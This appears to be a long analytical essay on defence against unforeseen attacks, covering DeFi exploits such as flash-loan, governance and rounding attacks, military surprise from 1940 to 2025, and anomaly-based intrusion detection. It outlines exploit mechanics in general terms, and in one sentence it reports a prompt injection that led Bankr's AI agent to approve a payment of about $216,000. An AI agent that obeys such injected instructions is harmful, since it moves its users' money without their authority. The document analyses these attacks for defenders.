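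Three days earlier, an attacker had used borrowed money to place a large bet through bZx, which caused bZx to pay about three times the usual price for a token that tracks bitcoin. The attacker had also borrowed some of the same token from another lender, and sold it while the price was still high, making about $350,000. bZx's code already contained a check that should have cancelled the bet, because the attacker's position was worth less than nothing as soon as it opened. The designers of bZx had therefore anticipated the danger, at least in general terms, but the attack succeeded because the check didn't run properly.

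Neither attacker chose the trade sizes very well. Qin and colleagues treated each attack as an optimisation problem and calculated that better sizes would have raised the profits to $829,500 and $1.1 million. Their program found those sizes in less than 13 milliseconds. The difficult part was therefore thinking of the sequence of steps, which anyone with the right software could then adjust to the state of the market.

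Qin and colleagues also consider some defences, such as a delay before a new price or vote takes effect and a limit on how far a single transaction can move a price. They admit that none is foolproof and that all would interfere with normal trading.

### Four years of incidents

*SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, covers 181 incidents on the Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain blockchains between April 2018 and April 2022. The victims lost at least $3.24 billion. Incidents rose from 3.1 a month in 2020 to 8.5 a month in early 2022, as people put much more money into decentralised finance.

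About 42% of the incidents involved coding mistakes in a contract, 40% involved flaws in the design of a service, and 30% involved the people and systems around the service, such as the theft of a private key, the secret code that authorises payments. Some incidents had more than one cause. The most common design flaw was an oracle that an attacker could manipulate through an exchange on the same blockchain, as in the second bZx attack. This flaw was involved in 28 incidents, or 15%, but few academic papers had addressed it.

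Many of these attacks were new to the victim but had been used before. In May 2021, an attacker manipulated prices to take money from a service called PancakeBunny. Within about two weeks, attackers used a similar method on three services that had copied its code. Zhou and colleagues also compared 173 contracts that attackers had exploited. Once minor details were removed, the code of 31 exactly matched that of an earlier victim, so defenders could have recognised them in advance by checking an up-to-date list of exploited contracts.

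### Fixes and the routes they left open

The toy lender could fix this by averaging the prices recorded in the last 150 blocks, the batches in which a blockchain processes transactions. On Ethereum, 150 blocks take about half an hour. A flash loan would no longer work, because the borrower has to repay it before the distorted price enters the average. An attacker with $200,000 of real money could leave the price at $800 until the next block, but that would raise the average only from $200 to $204.

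The attacker can still try to keep the price high over many blocks. This is expensive because other traders will profit at the attacker's expense by selling tokens to the pool. It is cheaper for an attacker who can decide which transactions enter several blocks in a row and so keep the other traders out.

Averaging also gives borrowers a new way to profit without manipulating the price. If the real price suddenly drops from $200 to $100, the average is still about $167 after 50 blocks. The lender will advance 75% of that, or $125, on a token worth $100. A shorter average would reduce this problem but make manipulation easier.

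Other attackers targeted votes rather than prices. Beanstalk, the project behind a dollar-tracking token, let people who had deposited assets vote on changes to its code. In April 2022, an attacker used flash loans to gain a large majority of the votes for one transaction and approved a proposal that handed over the project's reserves. The rules required a one-day wait for the proposal but let new depositors vote immediately. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) puts the loss at $182 million in its table of attacks. Such figures depend heavily on what people count. The same table gives $200 million for PancakeBunny, while Zhou and colleagues put the attacker's profit at $45 million.

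A delay in voting, which Qin and colleagues had already suggested, stops people from borrowing votes but not from buying them. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes a case from September 2026 in which somebody paid $20,200 for enough votes to take control of two applications whose contracts held $9.5 million. Neutron, the blockchain they ran on, had been in maintenance mode since June. The attacker took $1.8 million before the operators halted the network.

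Euler, a lending service, lost about $197 million in an attack in March 2023. It normally checked that borrowers could still cover their debts, but it didn't check after they donated part of their deposit to its reserves. The attacker deliberately became insolvent by donating, which nobody had seemed to have a reason to do, and then used a second account to collect the reward Euler paid to anyone who took over an insolvent loan. A flash loan supplied the capital, and the attack involved neither false prices nor votes. Euler's developers had added the donation function while fixing an earlier, less serious bug. The attacker later returned most of the money.

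### Balancer's rounding error

On 3 November 2025, an attacker stole money from Balancer, one of the best-known automated exchanges, by exploiting a flaw in how some of its pools rounded numbers. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* reports that, by the project's own figures, $121.1 million was stolen and $45.7 million of it was protected or recovered.

Contracts on Ethereum calculate in whole units, so they drop fractions. Rounding 9,999,999.9 down to 9,999,999 makes no practical difference, but rounding 9.9 down to 9 loses 9%. Balancer's pools normally held very large numbers of units. The attacker first reduced the balances to almost nothing, so the rounding error became a large part of each trade, and then repeated the trades many times. A consistency check in the code would have blocked such large changes in a full pool.

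Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the auditing firm OpenZeppelin, traced the history of the flaw. A programmer wrote in a comment in the original code that the rounding should have minimal effect, and would cause no error at all unless somebody replaced a certain function. In 2021, Balancer's developers introduced new kinds of pool that replaced this function, breaking the assumption on which the code depended. A later version of the comment left out the warning but kept the claim that the effect should be minimal.

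### Audits as threat lists

Four firms had audited Balancer, each checking a different part of the code for flaws. OpenZeppelin's second audit ended on 10 September 2021 and didn't cover the new kinds of pool, one of which appeared nine days earlier and another ten days later. According to *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), by Trail of Bits, the firm found the rounding problem in a related kind of pool in October 2021. It couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit the problem, so it recorded the severity as "undetermined". In September 2022, Trail of Bits reviewed the pools that the attacker later emptied, but its assignment explicitly excluded the library of mathematical functions that contained the problem.

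Both accounts come from firms with a reputation to defend, but they agree on the main point and include unflattering details, which makes them credible. Trail of Bits adds that few people in 2021 regarded rounding as a serious risk, because the largest thefts had other causes, such as stolen keys. Attackers then used rounding errors to empty Hundred Finance in 2023 and Sonne Finance in 2024. By November 2025 the technique was well known and Trail of Bits had made its own ratings stricter, but Balancer's older pools still ran code that auditors had judged by the standards of 2021.

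Euler had also been audited several times, and at least one firm had reviewed the change that introduced its flaw. Beanstalk's auditor said the vulnerable code was added after its audit. An audit in effect checks one version of a program against a list of threats, so it can miss a flaw because the list is incomplete or because the program has since changed.

Audit reports give some idea of how short the lists were. Zhou and colleagues examined 30 reports from six firms and found that, on average, a report explicitly covered 35% of the known types of contract-level incident but only 14% of the known types of design flaw. Both figures are underestimates, because auditors don't always write down everything they check, but the difference between the figures is probably real.

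Even so, audits seem to help. Attackers had struck 23 of 563 audited services, or about 4%, compared with 33 of 213 unaudited ones, or about 15%. Zhou and colleagues call this a rough approximation. Developers who pay for an audit are probably more careful in other ways. In a separate statistical analysis of past incidents, the researchers found no strong evidence that preventive measures, including audits, reduced the harm. An audit probably removes many of the easy routes of attack, which helps most when a service isn't worth a determined attacker's time, but Balancer and Euler were valuable enough to attract one.

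### Losses in 2026

The security firm Blockaid counted 212 incidents in the first half of 2026, with losses of $1.1 billion, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026*. Attacks on code made up nearly four-fifths of the incidents, but about $790 million of the losses came from the misuse of keys with special powers over a service. More than half of the total losses came from two thefts, $292 million from KelpDAO and $285 million from Drift, both of which Blockaid attributes to North Korean hackers.

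Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) says that neither of these large thefts exploited a flaw in a smart contract. As developers improved the code that protects large sums, attackers turned to deceiving employees over long periods to gain access to their computers. This looks like displacement to a very old class of attack, much as attackers moved to other targets after browsers became harder to attack.

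Blockaid recorded a few newer methods. Four incidents involved a recent feature that lets a wallet hand control to a smart contract. In May, an attacker used prompt injection to make an AI agent belonging to the service Bankr approve a payment of about $216,000. Prompt injection is the strongest candidate for a new class in the half-year's figures, but this case accounted for only about 0.02 per cent of the losses.

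Totals for the whole year are less certain. Whale Alert's *DeFi losses hit $1.3 billion in 2026* (2026) covers the period up to early September. Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Reach $8.7B in 2026, Outpacing Revenue* (2026), an AI-generated news item from November, attributes its far higher figure to the investment firm ARK. A wider definition or a very large theft in the autumn might explain the difference, but the higher figure needs confirmation.

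Harrison (2026), in *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack*, reports that Balancer's chief executive proposed a gradual closure in September, after attempts to make the project profitable again had failed.

### Were flash loans a new class of attack?

People manipulated markets long before blockchains existed, pushing a price up or down to profit from an agreement that depended on it. Somebody with $200,000 could carry out the toy attack without a flash loan. Qin and colleagues therefore describe flash loans as a mechanism that speeds up such attacks and makes them available to everyone.

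Flash loans removed two limits on manipulation, the need for capital and the risk that someone else would trade between the attacker's steps and spoil the plan. Nobody can trade between the steps when they all happen inside a single transaction. In the model of blocked routes, their payoffs stay much the same, but far more people can reach the best routes, and a failed attempt costs little more than a transaction fee.

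The Beanstalk attack may have a better claim to be new, although the assumption it exploited had also failed before. Voting rules like Beanstalk's rest on the assumption that people with many votes will suffer if the project fails, but a flash loan lets somebody hold the votes with nothing at stake. Investors in ordinary companies had borrowed shares to vote with them years earlier.

Flash loans seem to have made an old class of attack much cheaper. That was enough to defeat designers who had left market manipulation off their lists because it would cost an attacker too much. Balancer's programmers made a similar mistake when they noticed the rounding error and dismissed it as too small. In both cases, recording why they had dismissed the threat would have helped only if somebody had reviewed that reasoning when conditions changed.

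### How far the evidence applies elsewhere

DeFi provides unusually good evidence about attackers. The blockchain keeps a public, dated record of every transaction, including the attacker's, and nobody can quietly withdraw it. Researchers can copy the state of the market just before an attack and rerun the attack with different numbers, as Qin and colleagues did. Anyone can attempt an attack, and success pays immediately, so if a large, simple contract has held money for years without a theft, that is some evidence that it has no easy flaw. However, Balancer's flaw went unexploited for about four years.

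The public record of these attacks is incomplete. Zhou and colleagues relied on three public databases with no stated criteria for including incidents, and they suspect that many attacks on the underlying networks go unnoticed. When a thief uses a stolen key, the blockchain shows only a payment with valid authorisation. This is why the most expensive attacks of 2026 are among the least explained in the public record.

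In several ways, DeFi is also easier to attack than most other systems. Attackers can usually read the code and rehearse on an exact copy until the attack works, whereas an intruder in a company's network has to guess at much of its layout and may raise an alarm with each mistake. Many contracts are hard or impossible to change after release. A contract also pays at once unless it has a rule for delaying suspicious payments, whereas a bank can hold one for a day and ask the customer about it. Composition adds to the risk because a stranger can connect a service to a new one at any time without asking its designers. The speed at which attackers found new routes in DeFi is probably near the upper end of what defenders in other fields should expect, at least while most of those fields keep their systems private and their payments reversible.

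## How have armed forces fared against weapons and methods they did not expect?

Armies have repeatedly met weapons or methods that their plans left out, and some recovered much faster than others. This has happened even though defenders can spend years preparing and attackers cannot fully rehearse. A general can practise a river crossing but not the enemy's reaction to it, and may get only one attempt, whereas an attacker in decentralised finance can rehearse on an exact copy of the target.

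### Unknown weapons and unexpected uses

A technological surprise comes from a weapon that the defender doesn't know about or underrates. In a doctrinal surprise, the defender knows the weapons but doesn't expect the way the enemy uses them. (An army's doctrine is its settled idea of how to fight.)

In the opening chapter of *On Flexibility*, Finkel (2011) borrows the Israeli scholar Efraim Kam's distinction between ignorance of an innovation and failure to see what a known one could do. The Americans were ignorant of the Japanese torpedo used at Pearl Harbor in 1941, which could run in water they thought too shallow for torpedoes. The Israelis knew that the Sagger anti-tank missile existed but misjudged what Egypt could do with it in 1973.

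A country can be unprepared for a weapon it has already invented. In July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped strips of metal foil, or chaff, which filled German radar screens with false echoes. German engineers had already discovered the same technique, but their leaders had restricted work on it for fear that Britain would find out. The restrictions also held back work on a countermeasure.

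### Why defenders miss the signs

A simple lack of information roughly explains why the Japanese torpedo surprised its victims. But Handel (1977) argued in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* that more information doesn't necessarily bring a better warning.

Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) gave the best-known alternative. In 1941, American agencies held many relevant signals, but nobody put them together. Other signals pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, and this noise obscured some of the relevant ones. Bureaucracy delayed some reports, and secrecy kept others from people who needed them. According to the foreword, the danger lies less in misreading signals than in "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely".

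Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, attributed the major failures mainly to leaders' psychology and concluded that no reorganisation of the intelligence services could prevent such failures.

These explanations lead to different remedies. More sensors help if information is missing, and better sorting helps if noise hides the relevant information. Neither helps much if a commander explains away whatever contradicts an accepted belief. Handel also described a paradox that makes such beliefs dangerous. The riskier an attack looks, the less the defender expects it, which makes the attack less risky.

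### The Ardennes in 1940

In May 1940, French commanders expected the main German attack to come through central Belgium and sent their best mobile forces there. Weaker divisions held much of the line behind the Ardennes, a hilly forest with narrow roads. The high command thought the forest was passable, contrary to a common claim, but assumed that the Germans would need well over a week to get through and bring up the infantry and heavy guns for crossing the river Meuse. That would leave time to send reinforcements.

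The French already knew about the weapons Germany used against them in 1940. Germany had used tanks, dive bombers and radio together in Poland in September 1939, and France had about as many tanks, many with thicker armour. In 1938, a French general had run a map exercise in which German forces reached the Meuse in about 60 hours, but his superiors thought he was too pessimistic.

German armour reached the river on 12 May, the third day of the offensive, and crossed it the next day. The Germans bombed the French positions from the air for hours rather than wait for their heavy guns. The French timetable had been reasonable for an army that relied on artillery, but it failed when aircraft did the artillery's job. A week later, German tanks reached the Channel and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

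Missing information explains little of this. French airmen had reported long columns of vehicles in the forest, but the generals also had to attend to a real attack further north, which matched what they expected. Their expectation had been correct until early 1940, because the German plan had put its main weight in Belgium. The Germans changed the plan in February, after an aircraft carrying some of their plans came down in Belgium. In March, the French commander-in-chief committed his main mobile reserve to the far north.

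In *On Flexibility*, Finkel quotes the Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror on planners' common mistake of assuming that their own preparations won't influence the enemy's. The French had prepared well for an attack that the Germans then decided not to make.

### Anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles in 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal in small boats with large numbers of anti-tank weapons, including the Sagger, a missile that a soldier steers to its target through a trailing wire. Surface-to-air missiles protected the infantry from Israeli aircraft.

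The Israelis had previously owned a French missile that worked on the same principle as the Sagger. The Jerusalem Post's *Facing Apocalypse* reports that their Armored Corps had appointed a team to develop tactics against the Sagger but had not told the rest of the corps about the weapon. The Israeli air force had fought Egypt's missile network in 1970. Korn's *Electronic Summer* describes how the United States sent jamming equipment that year to protect Israeli aircraft. By 1973, the air force could jam the older SA-2 and SA-3 missiles but had no electronic countermeasure for the newer SA-6 and SA-7.

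The Israelis' assumptions came largely from their victory in 1967. In *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, Gawrych attributes that victory to intelligence, the air force and armour, and argues that it led the Israelis to expect both sides to perform as they had then, with the Arab armies again doing poorly. According to Bronfeld's *From the "Electronic Summer" of 1970 to the Winter of 1973*, Israel's deputy chief of staff said in June 1972 that the regular forces could stop a full Egyptian attack if a particular brigade was in Sinai and the air force performed as usual. In *Developing the Response to Surface-to-Air Missiles*, Finkel (2022) finds that the air force entered the war with considerable confidence, despite some concern about gaps in its knowledge of the SA-6.

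Israel's plan failed first on the ground. CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) describes how the Israelis sent tanks forward without infantry, which had worked in 1967. About half of the 293 tanks they had in Sinai at the start were out of action within 36 hours. Missiles fired from earth mounds on the Egyptian bank added to the losses. The Israelis had watched Egypt build these mounds and thought they were observation posts.

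The missiles' effect was soon exaggerated. Modern War Institute's *Reconstitution Under Fire* says that the Sagger and the surface-to-air missiles "decisively defeated" Israeli armour and airpower early in the war. The CIA analysts, however, estimated that enemy tanks had destroyed at least 75% of the Israeli tanks lost, and thought that poor Israeli tactics had made the Sagger look better than it was. Israel also lost fewer aircraft per flight than in 1967, but that figure doesn't measure how well the missiles protected troops, which is the purpose of air defence. They did this by preventing Israeli pilots from circling over the battlefield to support their own side.

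The anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles also made up for each other's limits. Tanks could have overrun infantry that had no anti-tank weapons, and aircraft could have bombed infantry that had no air defence. The combination was new to the Israelis, although they knew nearly all its parts.

Better intelligence might have helped, but there was already plenty of evidence that an attack was coming. Israel had also made the signs harder to read by occupying the bank of the Suez Canal. Before that, Egypt had to move large forces across the canal before it could attack, which gave Israel a warning. Afterwards, Egypt could gather those forces on its own side.

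### Drones in lorries in 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian airbases with small drones smuggled into Russia in lorries. The drones took off close to their targets, through roofs that opened by remote control. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine's security service said that it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed around half of those. Even the lower estimate represents a serious loss, because Russia no longer produces some of the bombers involved.

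By then, Russia had more experience of small drones than almost any other country. Both sides used them constantly at the front, and Ukraine had been attacking Russian airbases with long-range drones since 2022. Lorries, mobile phone networks and drone-control software were all in ordinary civilian use.

Russia seems to have relied on distance to protect its remote bases. A long-range drone has to cross hundreds of kilometres of defended airspace, and a small one can't fly that far. Distance gave no protection once the drones were launched next to the bases. A defence set up to detect drones coming from Ukraine would miss them, much as the filter described earlier checks the names of requested files but misses those inside an archive.

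How much Russian intelligence knew beforehand isn't public, so this case can't settle which explanation of surprise is right. But it does suggest that one victim's experience may do little to help the next. Less than two weeks later, Israel attacked Iranian air defences and missile launchers with drones that its agents had smuggled into Iran.

In all three wars, the attackers mostly used equipment the victims already knew about. A list of enemy weapons would have included nearly all of it, but would not have shown that aircraft could replace heavy guns, that the two missile systems could protect the same infantry, or that a lorry could serve as a launch site.

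### Finkel's case for recovery

Finkel argues that armies depend too heavily on intelligence and on predicting the next battlefield. He thinks prediction usually fails, so armies should prepare to recover from surprise. Marcus (2014), in a review of *On Flexibility*, describes Finkel's standard for success. The best result is a full recovery, in which the army devises a response that challenges the enemy in turn. The next best is neutralising the damage, followed by reducing it, and an army that can't do even that has failed.

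Finkel discusses several kinds of flexibility:

- **Conceptual and doctrinal flexibility** means having more than one way to fight and officers who are free to question the official one. Israel's tank forces were weak in this respect before October 1973.
- **Organisational and technological flexibility** comes from varied units and weapons, and from equipment that people can adapt. If tanks fail, infantry or artillery may be able to do the job.
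- **Flexibility in thinking and command** requires commanders who notice that a plan has failed and junior officers who can act without waiting for orders.
- **Rapid learning** requires a way to pass one unit's discovery to the others. The Armored Corps neglected this when it kept its work on the Sagger to a small team.

The Israeli tank forces are one of his examples of success. After the first defeats, crews began to post one tank to watch for missile launches so that the others could take cover. They also fired at the launch point, because a soldier who flinched while steering a Sagger missile was likely to miss. The best solution was the old practice of sending infantry and tanks forward together. According to the CIA, the Israelis had made the threat manageable within four or five days.

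Marcus notes that their weapons weren't especially varied, so most of the credit goes to junior commanders and an informal army culture. Standardisation also helped. Every tank of a given type had the same equipment layout, so men who had never met could form a crew and go straight into battle.

France, which Germany defeated in about six weeks in 1940, is one of his examples of failure. The French army preferred tightly controlled battles in which units waited for orders, and its supreme headquarters had no radio. On 14 May, an armoured division that was supposed to counter-attack near Sedan was instead spread out along a defensive line.

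By early June, however, the French had learned to defend villages and woods as separate strongpoints, which could let tanks pass and then fire on the infantry behind them. The troops in these strongpoints fought well when the Germans attacked again on 5 June, nearly four weeks after the offensive began. But France had already lost many of its best divisions in the north, and it signed an armistice on 22 June.

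A defender's recovery time therefore matters only in relation to how quickly the attacker can win. The German breakthrough became decisive in about ten days, but the French needed more than three weeks to change their methods. The Israelis needed less than a week, and the Egyptians gave them that time by stopping to consolidate after the crossing. When the Egyptians advanced again on 14 October, they reportedly lost 200 tanks in a day. If they had kept advancing in the first few days, the Israelis might have adapted too late, although an earlier advance would also have taken Egyptian troops beyond the protection of their missiles.

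### When prediction works

Britain's preparation for the V-1, a pilotless German flying bomb, is a well-documented example of successful prediction. The air defence commander, Roderic Hill, described it in a despatch published in the Gazette, the British government's official journal. His staff outlined the principles of a defence on 16 December 1943, six months before the first V-1 reached England, and revised the plan as estimates of the weapon changed.

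Meanwhile, Allied bombers attacked the launch sites. The Gazette records that the Germans responded by building simpler sites that were easier to hide. Reconnaissance aircraft photographed the first on 27 April 1944 and had located 66 by 12 June. The Germans had again turned to the nearest unblocked strategy, but finding the new sites gave the British further warning.

The main attack began on the evening of 15 June. Weapons and Warfare reports that in the next 24 hours the Germans launched 200 bombs, of which 144 crossed the coast and 73 reached Greater London. Hill ordered the prepared defences into place. The Gazette reports that the first anti-aircraft regiment to move was in position by the early hours of 17 June, and that the planners had calculated that the full deployment would take 18 days.

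Even after this successful prediction, the British had to change their defences. In mid-July, Hill moved the guns to the coast, where they could fire more freely and make better use of new radar and shells that exploded near their target. The guns then shot down a much larger share of the bombs. Britain had also foreseen the V-2 rocket, which began to hit London in September, but the rocket fell faster than sound and the British had no way to shoot it down.

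In 1967, Egypt sank the Israeli destroyer Elath, hitting it with three of four Styx missiles. Israel's navy then built small missile boats and practised tactics against the Styx. Crews used receivers to tell when enemy radar had found them, fired metal strips to divert the missile, and turned towards it to offer a smaller target. In 1973, the Arab navies fired about 50 missiles and hit nothing. If each missile had had a one-in-ten chance of hitting, the chance of all 50 missing would have been about 1 in 200. The CIA analysts add that the Arab crews made hits less likely by firing from maximum range and then fleeing, so the countermeasures only partly explain the misses.

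Wohlstetter proposed a middle course between relying on prediction and giving up on it. The Washington Examiner's *First Lady of Intelligence* quotes her recommendation to arrange in advance some actions that are worth taking even if a warning may be false. Israel did this on a small scale in 1973 when it moved an armoured brigade to the Syrian front several days before the war. But it refused to mobilise the whole army, partly to avoid appearing to provoke a war.

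### What the cases leave out

*Strategic Surprise* (Barnea, 2025) discusses Azar Gat's claim that every attempt by a state to achieve strategic surprise in the 20th century succeeded. Barnea replies that states should try to improve their intelligence rather than accept surprise as almost inevitable. The claim is also less discouraging than it sounds, because historians mostly study surprises that happened. A government may quietly cancel a planned attack if it sees its enemy preparing for it, and historians may never learn of the plan.

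An averted attack can look like a false alarm, even when there are records. In early 1973, Egyptian preparations pointed to war by April or May, and Israel raised its level of alert. No attack came. CIA analysts thought Egypt was waiting for the results of diplomacy, but Israel's readiness may also have had some influence. Israeli leaders who took the episode as a false alarm had less reason to believe the next warning.

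Finkel's evidence has a similar weakness. He examines only seven cases, four recoveries and three failures, and their outcomes were already known, which makes it easy to explain each one by how flexible the army was. In Sinai, the attacker's pause may have mattered as much as any quality of the Israeli army. Marcus would also have liked more cases from guerrilla wars, where armies have found it very hard to adapt.

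The armies that recovered were also general-purpose human organisations. Israel's jammers protected aircraft against two types of missile but not against the SA-6. Tank crews, however, could post a lookout and commanders could bring back infantry, though their plans called for neither. After crossing the canal, Israeli ground troops destroyed anti-aircraft missile sites that the air force had struggled to deal with. A virus scanner can't change its job in this way. People have to change it, though they may be able to do so quickly. A machine that could improvise would need to know far more about the world than a scanner does.

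## Can a model of normal behaviour catch attacks that no signature describes?

A defender who can't list attacks in advance may still be able to describe normal activity and treat everything else as suspect. This could expose even an attack nobody has thought of, provided that the attack looks unusual in whatever the detector measures. Researchers have worked on this idea for about forty years, and the main obstacle has been the amount of harmless activity that also looks unusual.

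### One event, two detectors

Denning (1987), in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, assumed that breaking into or misusing a computer leaves abnormal patterns in its audit records, which log what each user and program has done. Her model builds profiles of past activity and flags new activity that doesn't fit them, so it doesn't depend on any particular type of intrusion or on knowledge of a system's flaws.

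Suppose an accountant's user account logs in at 3 a.m. with the right password and downloads 900 files. A signature detector compares this activity with rules that describe known signs of attack, such as the byte pattern of an exploit or a long run of wrong passwords. Because the password is right and every request is well formed, no rule matches and the detector raises no alert.

An anomaly detector compares the same event with the accountant's profile. Say the accountant downloads 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 15. One of Denning's statistical models flags any value more than d standard deviations from the average. With d = 4, the upper limit is 40 + 4 × 15, or 100 files, so the download sets off an alarm even though the detector has no description of data theft.

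A signature detector can also catch attacks that a model of normal behaviour misses. If an attacker uses path traversal to request one forbidden file, a signature detector with the right rule identifies the attack immediately. A detector that only counts downloads would not flag it, because one request barely changes the daily total.

The choice of d affects how many harmless days also trigger an alarm. Whatever the pattern of downloads, at most 1/d² of days can fall outside the limits, which for d = 4 is 1 in 16. If the daily totals followed a bell curve, only about 1 in 16,000 would. The rate for real behaviour usually falls between these two figures, which differ by a factor of about 1,000.

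### Why most alarms can be false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out how rare false alarms must be for a detector to be useful. Its example is a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers produce a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, account for about 20 of those records.

Let p be the share of records that belong to intrusions, t the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless records that it flags by mistake. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is real is

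p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

If 20 in every million records come from intrusions, a detector that catches all 20 but wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 harmless records will also raise about 1,000 false alarms per million records. Only about 2% of its alarms will be real.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real, perfect detection | Share that are real, 70% detection |
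|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 67% | 58% |

Detecting more attacks does little to increase the share of alarms that are real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% increases that share by about 4 percentage points, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold while detection stays at 70% increases it by 46.

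Axelsson assumed that one security officer, who also had other duties, would deal with the alarms and would tolerate about half of them being false. Research on operators in power stations and steel mills suggested that most people would have stopped trusting the system by that point. Attackers can exploit this distrust. Axelsson mentions old advice in the security trade that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

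He compared this requirement with published tests and found that every anomaly detector raised at least ten times too many false alarms. Some signature detectors came close to meeting the requirement, though he doubted their results would hold on real networks. He also admitted that his scenario fits quick attacks better than long ones, such as a thief using a stolen account for weeks, which would leave far more than ten records.

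One possible remedy is to raise an alarm only when two different detectors agree. If each catches 70% of intrusion records, has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and makes its mistakes independently of the other, together they produce about one false alarm a day, and roughly nine alarms in ten are real. But they catch only 49% of intrusion records. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, because the same harmless behaviour, such as an accountant working through the night before a tax deadline, can trigger both detectors.

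### Sommer and Paxson's case against the usual approach

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors for network traffic, but hardly any organisation was using one that relied on machine learning. Most used Snort, a free signature system. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) tried to explain why machine learning had worked so well in other fields but was rarely used to detect network attacks.

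A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam and others they have kept, then decides which group a new message resembles. Nobody can supply examples of attacks that don't exist yet, so a detector meant to find them trains only on normal traffic and treats everything else as hostile. Sommer and Paxson say this closed-world assumption can work well if the model of normality is very precise or mistakes do little harm. An allowlist relies on the same assumption, but an administrator specifies the list exactly, whereas a detector has to infer the limits of normal activity from a sample. If that sample contains attacks nobody noticed, the detector will treat similar attacks as normal.

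Errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation, where an online shop loses very little by suggesting the wrong book. Each false alarm uses up an analyst's time, which adds up quickly, as Axelsson's figures show, and a single missed intrusion can compromise a whole organisation.

Even a correct alarm may be of little use, because finding that something is unusual is different from knowing that it is hostile. Sommer and Paxson call this difference the semantic gap. In the accountant's case, the detector has established only that 900 is above the usual 100. A thief may have the password, the accountant may be stealing files, or the company may have asked for copies before an audit. An analyst, or perhaps a language model in that role, has to find out which. The answer also depends on local policy, since file-sharing software may be acceptable at a university and forbidden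 at a bank.

Network traffic also varies far more than people tend to expect. Sommer and Paxson reproduce measurements of an office network from August 1989, plotted in intervals from 0.01 to 100 seconds. The traffic looks about equally jagged at every scale, whereas independent bursts would largely cancel out over the longer intervals. A sudden surge is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Totals over hours or days are steadier, but a small attack can go unnoticed in them.

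Finally, detectors are hard to test, and Sommer and Paxson thought that designing a sound evaluation was often harder than building the detector. Organisations rarely share recordings of their traffic because these contain private data, and removing it can also remove information the detector needs. When Sommer and Paxson wrote, many researchers still relied on simulated traffic more than ten years old.

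They still saw a use for machine learning, which they argued is good at finding activity similar to earlier examples without anyone having to describe that activity exactly. They concluded that anomaly detection is probably better suited to finding variants of known attacks than the new attacks people usually recommend it for. They also advised researchers to give each detector a narrow task and to work out what its alarms mean.

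Later practice seems to fit this conclusion. Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML* describes a machine-learning component that now comes with Snort and runs alongside its signatures. Cisco says the component can detect "zero-day variants", new exploits that resemble known ones, without new signatures. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it concerns less novel attacks, on which Sommer and Paxson expected such methods to work.

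The argument is weaker outside general network traffic. A controller in a water plant may exchange the same few messages with the same few machines for years. This makes a precise model of its behaviour much easier to build, and a single unfamiliar message might justify a phone call.

### How signatures can catch attacks their authors didn't know

People often contrast the two methods by saying that signature detection finds only known attacks. Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, tested this claim by running 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set. Of these attacks, 183 became known only after the rules were written, so they were zero-days for Snort. The rule writers could in theory have known about the other 173.

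Snort detected an average of 54% of the known attacks, for which its rules could have been written, and 17% of the unknown ones, for which they could not. Knowledge of an attack clearly matters, but contrary to the usual view, Snort also caught some unknown attacks and missed nearly half of the known ones.

Snort, a signature-based detector, could catch unknown attacks because often only one part of an attack is new. An intruder who exploits a new memory flaw may not know exactly where the processor will start running the hostile code. Intruders commonly put a long run of instructions that do nothing in front of the code, so that the processor can start anywhere in the run and still reach it. A rule that looks for this padding can detect the attack whichever flaw it exploits. Holm found that the unknown attacks Snort detected contained such padding, asked for files or commands already known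 to be sensitive, or interacted with a login mechanism.

Esler (2013), who worked for Sourcefire, the company behind Snort, described the same effect from the rule-writers' side in *Zero day attack protection*. He wrote that his colleagues "quite often" came across a vulnerability that an existing rule already covered. They called this prior coverage and simply added a reference to the old rule.

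However, a rule broad enough to cover future attacks will usually also match more harmless traffic. Axelsson pointed out that a rule's author can trade detection against false alarms by making the rule more or less general. Holm examined how prone the successful rules were to false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them, then conservatively estimated that Snort detects 8.2% of zero-days, which would be about 15 of the 183 attacks.

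An attacker can also get a copy of the rules and change the parts of an attack that match them. In an earlier evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, signature detectors did much worse on attacks that were new to them. Their false-alarm rates stayed about the same, but Axelsson suspected this was only because the harmless traffic in the test hadn't changed.

### Withholding an attack class from training

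Researchers can't test a detector on attacks that nobody has invented, so they usually leave a known kind of attack out of its training data and then measure how often it flags attacks of that kind.

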